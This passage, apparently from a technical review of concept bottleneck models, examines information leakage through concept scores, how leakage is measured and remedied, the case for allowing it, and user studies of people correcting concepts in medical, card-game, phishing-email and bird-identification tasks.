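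Leakage can also make a correct intervention harmful. If a person reads one of the ordinary emails with a score of 0.75, confirms that it applies time pressure and sets the score to 1, the filter will block the email.

### The first tests for leakage

In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) trained a separate bottleneck on the knee x-rays for each of the ten concepts. For comparison, they also predicted the arthritis grade from the true value of the same concept. The table gives the root mean square error, so lower is better.

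| Input to the prediction | One concept | All ten concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Scores from joint training | 0.44 to 0.50 | 0.42 |
| Scores from sequential training | 0.56 to 0.76 | 0.42 |
| Scores from independent training | 0.58 to 0.79 | 0.44 |
| True values | 0.59 to 0.80 | 0.16 |

Under joint training, any single concept's score predicted the grade almost as well as all ten scores together, and much better than the concept's true value did. The score must therefore have contained information about the grade beyond the concept's value. Joint training makes this more likely because it also adjusts the scores to reduce the label loss. The size of the effect depends on λ, the weight on the concept loss, and Margeloiu and colleagues used the same λ as Koh and colleagues.

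They also drew saliency maps, which mark the pixels that affect a score most. Even under independent training, the maps for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird and those for "leg colour" missed the leg. This evidence is weaker because, as the researchers acknowledge, saliency methods may not suit such models. Every bird of a species has the same labels, so a scorer can get the leg colour right by recognising the species from the bird's head.

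Training the scorer without showing it the label doesn't prevent leakage, as Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. Their task was to tell whether a handwritten digit is odd or even from two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". They removed every 4 and 5 from the data, so the true answer for both concepts was always no and couldn't help predict the label. They trained the scorer first and then trained a label predictor on its probabilities. The predictor was right 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

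This happens because a probability reflects how far an image lies from the boundary between "4" and "not 4", which varies with the digit's shape. Both scores correlated with the main direction in which the images differ (−0.72 and −0.67). That direction alone predicts whether a digit is odd or even with 86% accuracy.

Leakage gets worse when a concept is missing. In another experiment, Mahinpei and colleagues used three independent numbers, each positive or negative, and the label was whether at least two were positive. The inputs were seven quantities computed from the three numbers, but the bottleneck had concepts for only two of them. When those two numbers have the same sign, they determine the label; otherwise the third number does. A network that used the two true values therefore reached an area under the ROC curve (AUC) of only 0.875. The jointly trained bottleneck reached 0.999,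 because its two scores also carried information about the third number. Each score predicted that number's sign with an AUC of about 0.75.

Adding an unnamed value to hold the missing concept didn't solve the problem. The value held that concept in only some runs, and sometimes it contained information about the two named ones. Forcing the representations of different concepts to be uncorrelated also failed, because quantities with zero correlation can still depend on each other.

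### Measuring leakage

*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) proposed two measures of leakage based on mutual information. The mutual information I(a; b) is the average amount by which learning a reduces the uncertainty about b. It is zero if a and b are unrelated. The entropy H(b) is the uncertainty about b before learning anything. For a label equally likely to be yes or no, it is 1 bit.

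Concept-task leakage compares what a concept's score and its true value reveal about the label. Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, write it as

CTL = max(0, (I(ĉ; y) − I(c; y)) / H(y))

where ĉ is the score, c the true value and y the label. In the email example, the true value reveals nothing about the label, so I(c; y) = 0. The score settles the label for the 100 emails with time pressure and reveals nothing about the other 100, so I(ĉ; y) is 0.5 bits. With H(y) = 1, the leakage is 0.5. The score thus gives away half of the information in the label, and none of that comes from the concept.

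Inter-concept leakage compares how much two scores reveal about each other with how much the true values do:

ICL = max(0, (I(ĉᵢ; ĉⱼ) − I(cᵢ; cⱼ)) / √(H(ĉᵢ) × H(ĉⱼ)))

Parisini and colleagues give an example from cancer diagnosis. A tumour's grade describes how aggressive it looks under a microscope, and its stage how far the cancer has spread. The two tend to rise together, but doctors define and assess them separately. If the scores for grade and stage are more closely related than the true values are, the grade score a doctor reads may partly reflect evidence about the stage.

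Parisini and colleagues use the absolute difference for concept-task leakage instead of replacing negative values with zero. Their version therefore also rises when a score carries less information about the label than its concept does, which indicates a poor scorer rather than leakage. Both versions miss leakage when the score loses as much information as it gains. For example, if mistakes about time pressure remove 0.2 bits of information about the label and hints about the sender add 0.2 bits, both versions give zero.

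In their experiments, concept-task leakage was usually the larger problem. Accuracy on the concepts was a poor warning sign. In one artificial task, a model with clear leakage identified its concepts essentially as accurately as one without. They traced leakage to four main causes:

- The concept loss has too little weight in training.
- The concept set is incomplete.
- The model represents each concept by a long list of numbers, which has room for much else.
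- The label predictor is too simple for the true rule. If an email is suspicious when it has one of two features but not both, a linear predictor can't express this, so training pushes the missing information into the scores.

Moreau and colleagues add a squared version of concept-task leakage to the training loss, so that the model learns to avoid it. They tested this on news articles with photographs. Nobody had labelled the concepts, so the "true" concept values came from embedding similarities. The measure treats everything in those similarities as part of the concept, so it can't detect information that had already leaked into them.

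### What the measures miss

Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, built a benchmark from artificial data in which the true concepts and the rule for the label are known. In one task, a program draws robots, and the shape of body parts such as the head and feet determines whether each robot is a Glorp or a Drent. They compared a standard bottleneck with three designs that let more information through. A concept embedding model represents each concept by a list of numbers, a probabilistic bottleneck represents it by a random variable, and an energy-based bottleneck learns to detect concepts and predict the label together.

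| Design | Concept-task leakage | Inter-concept leakage | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard bottleneck | 0.052 | 0.012 | 77.6% |
| Concept embedding model | 0.098 | 0.024 | 85.8% |
| Probabilistic bottleneck | 0.108 | 0.041 | 86.1% |
| Energy-based bottleneck | 0.002 | 0.000 | 74.0% |

The energy-based model predicts the label directly from its encoding of the image and doesn't use its concept scores until somebody intervenes. Both measures show almost no leakage because they examine only the scores and can't detect a path that bypasses them. They would also miss the residual in the hybrid post-hoc model, which leaves the concept scores unchanged. The leakage figures come from a single run, but this problem doesn't depend on the exact numbers.

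A better test has to involve the prediction. Skirzyński and colleagues replaced each concept score with a typical high value if the model had judged the concept present, and with a typical low value otherwise. This leaves every yes/no judgment unchanged, so a prediction that rests only on the concepts should stay the same. With the label-free method and three sets of concepts scored by CLIP, accuracy on the robots they intervened on fell by 5 to 11 points. Supplying the true yes/no answers instead lowered it by 5 to 15 points, so most of that drop came from losing the information in the scores beyond yes or no.

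A similar problem appeared with real photographs of 25 bird species. The label-free model's accuracy fell from 84.8% to 44.5% when the researchers replaced every concept score with the human answer. The same change raised the accuracy of a bottleneck trained on human concept labels from 39.6% to 70.6%. These figures come from one run, and they don't separate leakage from scores that were misnamed from the start. Either way, the label-free model was not predicting from the concepts as people understand them.

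### Yes/no scores

The simplest strict remedy is to round every score to yes or no. In the email example, 0.95 and 0.75 both become 1, so the label predictor can no longer separate the phishing emails from the others. Parisini and colleagues write that a bottleneck with yes/no scores and independent training by definition can't leak.

Yes/no answers can also leak information beyond the concepts they name. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes/no concepts can capture a good deal about the images. The 112 bird concepts can in principle distinguish far more kinds of input than there are photographs. A single answer can also leak if the scorer's mistakes follow a pattern. For example, if the scorer marks time pressure as present whenever the sender is unknown, the answer carries information about the sender.

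Independent training keeps the label predictor from fitting to the scorer's mistakes, because the predictor learns from the true answers. A rule written by a person gives the same protection. Skirzyński and colleagues point out that developers now use this design in software, where a language model chooses among fixed answers to a developer's questions and the developer's rule turns those answers into a decision. The model's mistakes can still make the decision wrong, but nobody has tuned the rule to benefit from them.

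In the hospital experiments of McInerney and colleagues, rounding continuous scores to yes/no answers lowered accuracy on every task. For predicting deaths, the yes/no answers did about as well as the diagnoses the hospital had recorded, which suggests that the probabilities carried extra information that rounding removed. This evidence is weak, however, because the recorded diagnoses are unreliable.

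### Bottlenecks made of written text

Another strict remedy replaces the list of scores with ordinary sentences. Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues (2026), in *Caption Bottleneck Models*, do this for images:

1. A vision-language model, Qwen3-VL, writes several descriptions of each picture, usually five. The prompt asks for features such as colour, shape and texture and discourages naming the object.
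2. A program replaces any class name or name of a broader group with a neutral phrase such as "the object".
3. RoBERTa, trained on the censored descriptions, predicts the class from each one, and the system averages the results. It never receives the picture or its embedding.
4. To find the concepts, a program deletes phrases from the descriptions and measures how much the score of the correct class falls. The phrases that matter most, grouped by meaning, become the concepts for that class.

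The method was right 96.4% of the time on CIFAR-10, 76.9% on the birds and 73.9% on ImageNet. HybridCBM, a recent bottleneck that predicts from image features, reached 97.9%, 84.3% and 83.7%. The gap was largest on 102 kinds of flower, where the method scored 84.2% and HybridCBM 99.2%. The two methods use different underlying models, so the text may account for only part of the gap.

Cagliyan and colleagues call the design "leakage-free by construction". It does guarantee that all the information passes through text that a person can read. But the model that writes the text receives the whole picture and may recognise the object. Suppose it identifies a cardinal by its face and then writes "a pointed red crest", although a branch hides the crest. Even after the program removes the word "cardinal", the description still conveys the species through a feature that isn't visible. Word choice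 could also reveal the class, even with names removed, if the model tends to call certain species "striking". A designer could test for descriptions of hidden features by covering the crest in a picture and checking whether the text still mentions it.

The prediction is also harder to follow than a weighted sum. A person can compare each sentence with the picture, but RoBERTa has over 100 million weights, so they can't work out how the sentences led to the class. To show that the text controls the prediction, the researchers inserted one phrase typical of the correct class into each description. On the classes with the most errors, accuracy rose by 12 to 14 points. The phrases affect the classifier, but the researchers used the correct class to choose them, and a phrase that hints at the class would raise accuracy even if the photograph didn't show the feature.

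*Simulating Concept Bottlenecks with Vision-Language Models* describes a related system, LangCBM. A vision-language model writes a description of the visual concepts, and a small second stage extracts the concepts and predicts the label. The paper reports that LangCBM is competitive with other bottlenecks in concept and label accuracy, and that it predicts well after interventions. Unlike Cagliyan and colleagues, the researchers train the model that writes the text, first on examples and optionally with reinforcement learning. The choice of reward matters. Rewarding correct concepts encourages accurate descriptions of the picture, but rewarding the correct label would also encourage wording that reveals the label, just as joint training encourages scores that reveal it.

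### Answers coloured by an overall impression

Prompted features raise the same worry. A language model that reads a whole email may treat it as suspicious and then answer yes to every borderline question. Psychologists call this the halo effect when people do it in rating others. Each answer would then partly reflect the model's guess about whether the email is phishing, even after rounding to yes or no.

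A halo effect could explain why Llama 2's grammar ratings predicted experts' grades in the study by Balek and colleagues, and why a correct reply scored far higher than a wrong one even on "fails to consider context" in the work of Go and colleagues. Both results have other possible explanations. The hospital data are evidence against a halo effect, since rounding to yes or no seems to have removed the extra information. None of these studies was designed to test for one.

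A designer can test whether the model's overall impression of an email influences its answers about individual concepts. One way is to replace the sender's address with a suspicious one and ask again whether the email applies time pressure. The correct answer hasn't changed, so if the model's answers shift towards yes across many emails, the overall impression is influencing them. Another way is to measure inter-concept leakage on emails that people have labelled. If people's answers on time pressure and attachments are unrelated but the model's tend to agree, something other than the two concepts connects the model's answers. Showing the model only the passage relevant to each question should reduce the effect, as long as the passage isn't selected using an overall impression.

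### The case for allowing leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga's defence begins with incomplete concept sets. A set is complete if the input adds no information about the label once we know the concepts, or I(y; x | c) = 0. Real sets are rarely complete, because concept labels are expensive and nobody knows in advance which concepts a task will need. Having a language model write the list doesn't solve this, since the resulting bottlenecks still tend to be less accurate than ordinary networks. Some useful features may also have no name.

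Espinosa Zarlenga cites surveys and user studies in which people care more about accuracy than about interpretability, and concludes that a practical model needs a way to use information that the concepts lack. The aim should then be to control leakage rather than eliminate it.

Leakage counts as benign in this account if one can divide what the model computes into a part for each concept, which an intervention replaces, and a remainder r, and if two conditions hold:

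- Sufficiency: the remainder contains everything about the label that the concepts lack, so I(y; r | c) ≈ I(y; x | c).
- Localisation: what a concept reveals about the label is in that concept's own part, so replacing that part has the effect that the concept should have.

To encourage this, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a term to the training loss that penalises the model for predicting the wrong label under full intervention. In a full intervention, the program replaces all of a training example's concept scores with their true values and leaves the remainder unchanged. If the term has a very large weight, the result is close to independent training.

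The connection with sufficiency takes only a few steps. With the best possible label predictor, the average penalty equals H(y | c, r), the uncertainty about the label that is left once one knows the concepts and the remainder. This can be rewritten as

H(y | c, r) = H(y | c) − I(y; r | c)

The first term on the right depends only on the data, so training can reduce the penalty only by increasing the second term, the information that the remainder adds to the concepts.

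The proof assumes that an intervention changes only the concept's own part, so it doesn't establish localisation. Espinosa Zarlenga argues for localisation from the tendency of neural networks to learn simple solutions. It is simpler to read a concept from the place where training always puts its true value than to encode it again elsewhere. In an experiment that supports this argument, Espinosa Zarlenga trained an ordinary network without any concept loss but overwrote 22 of its values with true concepts for the added term. Afterwards, those 22 values predicted their concepts with an average AUC of 0.81, although nothing had explicitly trained them to do so.

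The main test used the bird photographs with only 22 of the original 112 concepts, drawn at random in groups such as wing colour. One model had the 22 concept scores plus 500 unnamed values and was trained with the added term. A strict model had only the 22 concepts and used independent training.

The model with unnamed values identified 73.3% of the birds, and the strict model identified 47.6%. Their concept scores were about equally good, with AUCs of 0.937 and 0.939. Interventions also improved the leaky model's predictions, though they had hardly done so without the added term.

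Espinosa Zarlenga then compared the five inputs with the largest weights for each species. On average, the leaky model shared 4.31 of its top five with the strict model, although the leaky model had 522 inputs. Two strict models that differed only in their random starting point shared 4.45. Without the added term, the leaky model shared only 2.01 with the strict model. Espinosa Zarlenga asks why the leaky model should not count as interpretable if the strict one does.

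The method also worked on several other data sets, with some conditions. The model needs unnamed values to hold the extra information separately from the named concepts. On animal photographs with only nine of 85 concepts, the added term made a bottleneck without unnamed values more accurate, but the bottleneck lost accuracy as people corrected its concepts, because each correction erased the extra information that had leaked into them. On a set of scenes with only about 20 pictures per class, Espinosa Zarlenga also switched off 75% of the unnamed values at random during training, to keep the model from using them to memorise the pictures.

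### What 500 unnamed values leave unexplained

These results refute the claim that leakage always makes interventions useless, but they don't show that the 22 concepts explain the predictions. The leaky model is right on about 73 of every 100 photographs, and the strict one on about 48. So the strict model, using the same concepts, gets wrong at least a third of the photographs that the leaky model gets right.

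The comparison of the top five weights is weak evidence about whether the prediction rests only on the named concepts, because many small contributions can outweigh a few large ones. Suppose five concepts each have a weight of 2 and a score of 1, so together they contribute 10. If 500 unnamed values of 0.5 each have a weight of 0.1, they contribute 500 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 25, and none of them appears in the top five. The unnamed values also aren't limited to the range from 0 to 1, so one with a small weight can still have a large effect. A more informative test would replace the 500 values with their averages and measure how far accuracy falls, but the paper doesn't report such a test.

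Some predictions must depend entirely on the unnamed values. Every bird of a species has the same concept labels in these data, and with only 22 of the 112 concepts, some species may well have identical labels. The model can't use the listed concepts to tell such species apart.

Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a partial explanation is still useful, and that a strict model with an incomplete set of concepts can't fully explain its predictions either. The second point confuses explaining the true label with explaining the model's prediction. If a strict model uses yes/no scores and a linear predictor, its scores and weights may not explain why a bird is a crow, but they fully explain why the model predicted that it was one, even when the model is wrong. A leaky model's scores and weights don't fully explain its predictions. This distinction also gives critics of leakage a testable claim, which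 they have been accused of lacking. If two inputs have the same concept scores but get different predictions, the model's predictions don't rest on the named concepts alone.

Predictions that rely on information outside the named concepts can also fail without warning. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that leaky models may learn shortcuts but sets this aside as a general problem of neural networks. The problem matters more here, because people choose a bottleneck partly to see such shortcuts. In the robot benchmark, a robot's type depended partly on whether its feet were pointed or flat. The concept list contained only the six foot shapes that appeared in training, and 40% of the test robots had other shapes. The embedding model's internal values encoded whether an unfamiliar foot was pointed, and a separate classifier could recover this with at least 99% accuracy. But the label predictor had not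 learned to use this information for the unfamiliar shapes. In four runs, accuracy was about 90% on robots with familiar feet and between 71% and 83% on the others.

The standard bottleneck did no better on robots with unfamiliar feet. Even with every concept corrected, it was right on 77% of those robots and 92% of the rest. Before any corrections, the embedding model was more accurate across all robots, at 85.8% against the standard bottleneck's 77.6%. Allowing leakage did improve accuracy, as Espinosa Zarlenga argues, but it didn't make up for the missing concept.

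Partial explanations would be more useful if people could see how partial they are. The phishing filter with a residual could report that the named features contributed −2.0 and the unnamed part +3.0, so the user could see that the listed features didn't cause the block. Steerling-8B reports its residual separately in this way. These figures are meaningful only if the unnamed part doesn't also encode the named concepts (the localisation condition). Espinosa Zarlenga's added term makes that more likely but can't guarantee it.

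Leakage can also help a designer improve the list of concepts. Mahinpei and colleagues suggest comparing predictions from continuous scores with predictions from yes/no answers. If the continuous scores give much better predictions, the list is probably incomplete, and an expert can look for what is missing. In the phishing filter, the designer could collect the emails on which the two versions disagree, show them to a language model and ask what distinguishes them. If the answer is the sender's address, the designer can add a fourth question about it and may no longer need the leaked information.

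## Do named concepts help people correct models and decide better?

One argument for named concepts is that people can act on them. A developer can delete a concept that misleads the model, and a user can correct a concept score or overrule the prediction. The first evidence came from simulations in which a program took the person's place.

Koh and colleagues ran such a simulation on knee x-rays and bird photographs, replacing concept scores with the true values from the data set. Correcting two of the ten x-ray concepts cut the error in the arthritis grade from above 0.4 to about 0.3. For the birds, they corrected related concepts together, such as all the wing colours, because a person who sees a black wing can answer for every wing colour at once. Accuracy rose there too, but a large gain required correcting several such groups.

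Of the training methods, independent training gave the lowest x-ray error once all ten concepts were correct. A jointly trained model with little weight on the concept loss got slightly worse when the program corrected its concepts, presumably because its scores had drifted away from the named concepts.

Koh and colleagues call the bird results optimistic because the simulated expert never makes a mistake and every bird of a species has the same concept values. The x-ray concept values came mostly from one radiologist, so the x-ray results are a hint that a radiologist working with the model could do better than either alone. Koh and colleagues say that only careful studies with people could establish this.

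### Deleting a misleading concept

An intervention corrects one prediction, but a developer may want to correct the model itself. Yuksekgonul and colleagues tried this by editing the label predictor of their post-hoc bottleneck. They built ten tasks in which one class appeared with a misleading concept during training. In one, every training photograph of a table also showed a dog, but the test photographs of tables didn't. They then set the weight of "dog" for the class "table" to zero.

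This raised average accuracy over the ten tasks from 0.656 to 0.686. A second step, which rescales the remaining positive weights for the class to restore their original total, raised it to 0.750. That is almost half of the way from 0.656 to the 0.859 achieved by retraining on images from the test setting. For example, suppose the weights for "table" are 2.0 for "dog", 1.5 for "legs" and 0.5 for "wood". Deleting "dog" leaves 2.0 of the original 4.0, so "table" may lose to classes that kept all their weights. Doubling the other two weights to 3.0 and 1.0 restores the total. The edit needed no new images, but the researchers had to know which concept was misleading.

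With a residual, the same edit raised accuracy only from 0.657 to 0.713, probably because the residual still carried information about the dog.

In a second experiment, people had to find the misleading concepts themselves. The study was aimed at machine-learning practitioners and researchers, and 30 volunteers took part. For each of nine tasks, they saw the ten concepts with the largest positive weights for the affected class and chose which ones to delete. In one task, every keyboard photograph used to train the model also showed a cat. The volunteers spent about 34 seconds on each task and deleted between three and four concepts. They were not told the model's accuracy before or after the deletions. The table gives the accuracy on the affected class.

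| Edit | Plain bottleneck | With residual |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.620 | 0.642 |
| Same number of concepts deleted at random | 0.604 | 0.622 |
| Concepts deleted by the volunteers | 0.719 | 0.736 |
| Concepts deleted by a program that could see the test accuracy | 0.740 | 0.766 |
| Retraining on images from the test setting | 0.824 | 0.856 |

Every volunteer improved the model on average, and eight improved it on all nine tasks. The choice of concepts mattered, because deleting concepts at random lowered accuracy.

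This time the residual made almost no difference, with a gain of 0.094 compared with 0.099 for the plain bottleneck. The concepts came from ConceptNet and CLIP instead of labelled example images, and they may have captured the cat more fully, leaving less about cats for the residual to learn. Chance could also explain the result, because most of these averages have standard errors of 0.02 to 0.04.

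This is good evidence that names can guide useful edits, even though nobody had checked CLIP's scores against human labels. But the right edits were easy to spot, because a cat is clearly irrelevant to identifying a keyboard. If the misleading concept had been a desk, the volunteers might have kept it. The accuracy figures also cover only the affected class, so they don't show whether the edits caused mistakes on other classes.

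### How many concepts people can check

The volunteers had ten concepts to read, but many explanations are longer. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) includes one that uses 37 concepts to explain why a model classified a scene as a bedroom, beginning with +4.2 for "bed", −1.5 for "coffee table" and +1.3 for "sky".

Researchers tested how well 125 crowdworkers could use concept-based explanations. Each participant saw ten photographs. Three groups marked which concepts were present in each photograph, from a list of 8, 16 or 32, and a program used their marks to compute a score for each of four classes. The researchers then checked whether the highest-scoring class was the one the model had predicted. A fourth group saw example images for each class instead of concepts and guessed the model's prediction from those.

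| | 8 concepts | 16 concepts | 32 concepts | Example images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the concepts present that people recognised | 71.7% | 61.0% | 56.8% | none shown |
| Model's prediction identified | 64.8% | 63.2% | 63.6% | 60.0% |
| Median time per image | 17.4 s | 27.5 s | 46.2 s | 11.6 s |

Concepts gave little or no advantage over example images. The difference was three to five points, which is small compared with the standard deviations of 22 to 30 points across participants.

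The researchers chose photographs for which correct marks always lead to the model's prediction, so a participant who recognised every concept would have scored 100%. Mistakes about the concepts lowered the participants' score by more than a third. Koh and colleagues' simulated expert made no such mistakes, so real users may gain much less from interventions than the simulation suggests.

Ramaswamy and colleagues also asked participants to choose between explanations with 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 concepts, with the longer ones accounting for more of the model's predictions. Most participants (82%) chose 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and only 6% chose 64. The researchers recommend an upper limit of 32.

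That limit applies to a single explanation, so a bottleneck with hundreds of concepts can stay within it by showing only the few that matter most for each prediction. This is enough for checking the concepts the model used, but someone who suspects the model missed a concept still has to search the whole list.

### Doctors and card players

Furby, Cunnington and colleagues studied what happens when people intervene on a bottleneck that advises them. Their 2025 paper, *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, reports one study with doctors and one with card players.

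Twelve doctors and trainees with expertise in dermatology each looked at ten photographs and decided whether they showed a melanoma or a seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth. The model was right on seven of the ten. Participants saw its scores for 22 concepts and could move a slider for each one to see how the diagnosis changed. The seven who used the sliders were right 78.6% of the time and the other five 78.0%, but a study this small could have detected only a very large difference.

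The participants' changes mostly made the concept scores more accurate, but they didn't improve the model's own diagnoses overall. Only 14 of the 93 changes altered the predicted diagnosis. Furby and colleagues suggest that the model weights the concepts differently than a doctor would. A doctor can therefore accurately correct the score for whether a lesion is scaly and see the diagnosis stay the same or get worse.

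In the second study, 104 people, mostly university staff and students, played blackjack with advice from a model that looked at pictures of the cards. The concepts described the player's total and the dealer's cards. Showing players these concepts raised their share of best moves from 84.6% to 91.0% with an accurate model and from 78.1% to 81.4% with a less accurate one (p = 0.042 for both together). Sliders brought no significant improvement, and only 23 of the 52 players given sliders used them. On test images, the accurate model chose the best move 98.9% of the time, so players with that model would probably have done even better by always following its advice.

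Furby and colleagues also warn that doctors may trust the model too much. The doctors who never moved a slider agreed with the model on 82% of the photographs, although it was right on only 70%. Those who moved sliders agreed with the model's first answer 66% of the time. This is weak evidence of over-trust, because a doctor and a model can reach the same diagnosis independently.

### Emails and sparrows

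The largest study of the question is *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* by Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026). They criticise the blackjack study for having only 13 people in each group and for using sliders to change true-or-false concepts. The dermatology study had no group that worked without concepts, so it can't show whether the concepts helped.

Their own two studies had 705 participants after exclusions. In the first, 363 people judged whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent. In the second, 342 judged whether photographs showed a Le Conte's sparrow or a Savannah sparrow. The researchers expected the email task to be familiar and its concepts vague, such as "operational tone". They expected the bird task to be unfamiliar, but with concepts anyone could see, such as "striped chest".

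Each bottleneck had six concepts, partly because of the findings of Ramaswamy and colleagues. The researchers trained its two stages independently and assigned participants to one of four levels of support:

- no support
- the model's label only
- the label and six boxes, which were blue for concepts the model had detected and grey for the others
- the same display, but with boxes that participants could click to switch a concept on or off and see whether the label changed

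Everyone classified ten items without feedback. The researchers chose the items so that the model was right on eight of them. The five most accurate people in each group won £5.

| Support | Emails, share right | Birds, share right | Birds when the model was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% | 74% |
| Label only | 81% | 79% | 85% |
| Label and concepts | 83% | 82% | 90% |
| Label and clickable concepts | 83% | 83% | 89% |

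On the emails, all three kinds of support were significantly better than none, but they didn't differ significantly from each other. When the model was wrong, people who saw only the label were right on 55% of the emails, and people who also saw the concepts were right on 68% (p = 0.047). A plausible reason is that a reader who sees "problem alert" marked as active for an ordinary newsletter has reason to doubt the label. The result is fragile because it only just reaches significance, and the group with clickable concepts did not do significantly better than the label-only group on the same emails.

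On the birds, both groups with concepts did significantly better than people without support, while the label-only group did not. But when Bogani and colleagues compared the concept groups directly with the label-only group, the difference of three or four points was not significant, so the results don't establish that concepts are better than a label alone. Concepts also didn't protect people from the model's mistakes. On the birds that the model got wrong, all three supported groups did worse on average than people without support, though not significantly.

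A person who always accepted the model's label would have been right 80% of the time. The groups with concepts did two or three percentage points better than that, and seven to ten points better than people working without the model.

The comparison with people without support is less certain in the bird task. The researchers excluded 38% of participants, mostly for failing attention checks, and most of those excluded were in the group without support. The people who remained in that group were probably unusually attentive, so the study may understate how much support helps.

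The researchers also removed the senders' addresses from the emails, because participants could otherwise have recognised fraud without looking at the concepts. Real users can see these addresses, so they may need the concepts less, but they may also be better at noticing when the model is wrong.

### People who never changed a concept

About a third of the participants with clickable concepts never clicked on one (31 of 87 in the email study and 30 of 86 in the bird study). When Bogani and colleagues excluded these people, the group's average accuracy on birds rose from 83% to 86%, significantly higher than the label-only group's (p = 0.049). Excluding them from the email study did not produce a significant difference.

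Self-selection could explain this difference, because people who click may be more careful and might have done better with any kind of support. The label-only group still includes its less careful members, so the comparison is no longer between randomly formed groups.

Bogani and colleagues accept that this may explain part of the result, but they doubt that it explains everything, because leaving out the same kind of people did not improve accuracy on the emails by a similar amount. Their supplementary tables do, however, show a shift in the same direction. The exclusion raised the odds of a correct answer from about 1.15 to 1.4 times those of the label-only group on the emails, and from about 1.4 to 1.9 times on the birds. Self-selection could therefore account for a good part of the improvement.

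They also attribute the rise on the birds mainly to greater resistance to the model's errors, but more of it came from birds that the model got right. Accuracy rose from 60% to 65% on the birds that the model got wrong, and from 89% to 91% on the others. Because the model was wrong on only two items in ten, the first change adds about 1 point to the average and the second about 1.6. In the supplementary tables, too, the active participants did significantly better than the label-only group only on birds that the model got right.

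The participants who clicked were more likely to change concepts that the model had wrong than those it had right. They changed 33% of the wrong concepts and 5% of the right ones on the birds, and 22% and 9% on the emails. They also answered correctly more often on birds for which they had changed a concept (88%) than on other birds (79%), but not on emails (82% and 83%). The bird result has the same weakness as the exclusion, because people chose when to click. A fairer test would randomly assign some people to a version in which they must confirm or correct each concept before answering.

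### Trust and confidence

Concepts had little effect on how much people said they trusted the model. Neither study found a significant difference in overall trust score between the three supported groups. After excluding people who never clicked, Bogani and colleagues found a difference on one of the eight questions, the one about whether the system can do the task better than a novice. On a seven-point scale, the median rating for the emails was 3.5 among people who clicked and 4 in the label-only group. For the birds, the medians were 4 and 5, respectively.

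Lower trust may have been appropriate, since people who inspected the concepts could see the model making mistakes. But it is a problem when wrong concepts lead people to reject a correct label, and an exploratory analysis of the bird data suggests that this can happen. When people could see the concepts but not change them, each additional wrong concept tended to make them less likely to accept a correct label. There was no such tendency among people who could change the concepts. The difference between the groups was barely significant (p = 0.042), and no bird had more than two wrong concepts, so this needs a larger test.

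Clickable concepts made people more confident in their bird judgements. Their median rating was 4 on a scale from 0 to 6, compared with 3 for people without support. Confidence in the email judgements was about the same in every group.

### When language models supply the concept labels

The bird study used the familiar species-level labels. For the email study, language models generated the labels from prompts that included expert annotations of some emails, according to the paper's supplement. *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid* (Toth, Gruschka and Bisztray, 2025) describes part of this process for a later version of the data set. Two experts labelled 99 emails with the main action each one requests, such as opening an attachment or replying. Gemini 2.5 Flash matched the experts' answer in all five of its attempts on 98% of the emails, compared with 62% for a small open model, Qwen 2.5-7B.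 Toth and colleagues then used Gemini to fill in the missing labels for 3,000 emails.

Participants, however, saw the outputs of simple classifiers rather than a language model's answers. Bogani and colleagues trained one classifier for each concept on sentence embeddings, with the machine-made labels as targets. Some of these classifiers were poor. On 1,000 test emails, the one for attachments found only 7% of the emails labelled as asking the reader to open an attachment, and the one for replies found 24% of those labelled as asking for a reply. A grey "attachment interaction" box was therefore very weak evidence that an email didn't ask the reader to open an attachment. The bottleneck still classified 92% of the emails correctly, because it can predict accurately even when some of its concepts are inaccurate.

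Some boxes also had the wrong name, because the researchers reworded several names to make them easier to understand and sometimes changed the meaning. They trained one bird classifier on "brown crown", a colour, but showed it to participants as "crested head", defined as a small tuft of feathers. The classifier for a buff nape (the back of the neck) became "warm-coloured eyebrow". In the email study, "curiosity" became "update notification". A participant who checked the bird's eyebrow and corrected the box was changing a score that the model had learned from the colour of the neck.

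The boxes also showed only whether the model had detected each concept, but the label depended on how strongly it had detected them, so two emails with the same boxes lit could get different labels. The instructions included this explanation, but participants could not see the strengths.

All three faults probably made the concepts less useful. A current language model that reads an email and answers "Does it ask the reader to open an attachment?" would almost certainly find more than 7% of such requests, and the question itself would name the feature. The two studies may therefore underestimate how much good prompted features can help people.

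People may gain most when they know the right value of a concept better than the model does. Furby and colleagues describe an earlier study by Mysore and colleagues of a system that recommends documents. The system represented each user's interests as a list of concepts, some generated automatically. When users edited these concepts, the recommendations became 20% to 47% more accurate. Users know their own interests best, whereas a participant who had never heard of a Le Conte's sparrow had to judge the bird from one photograph.
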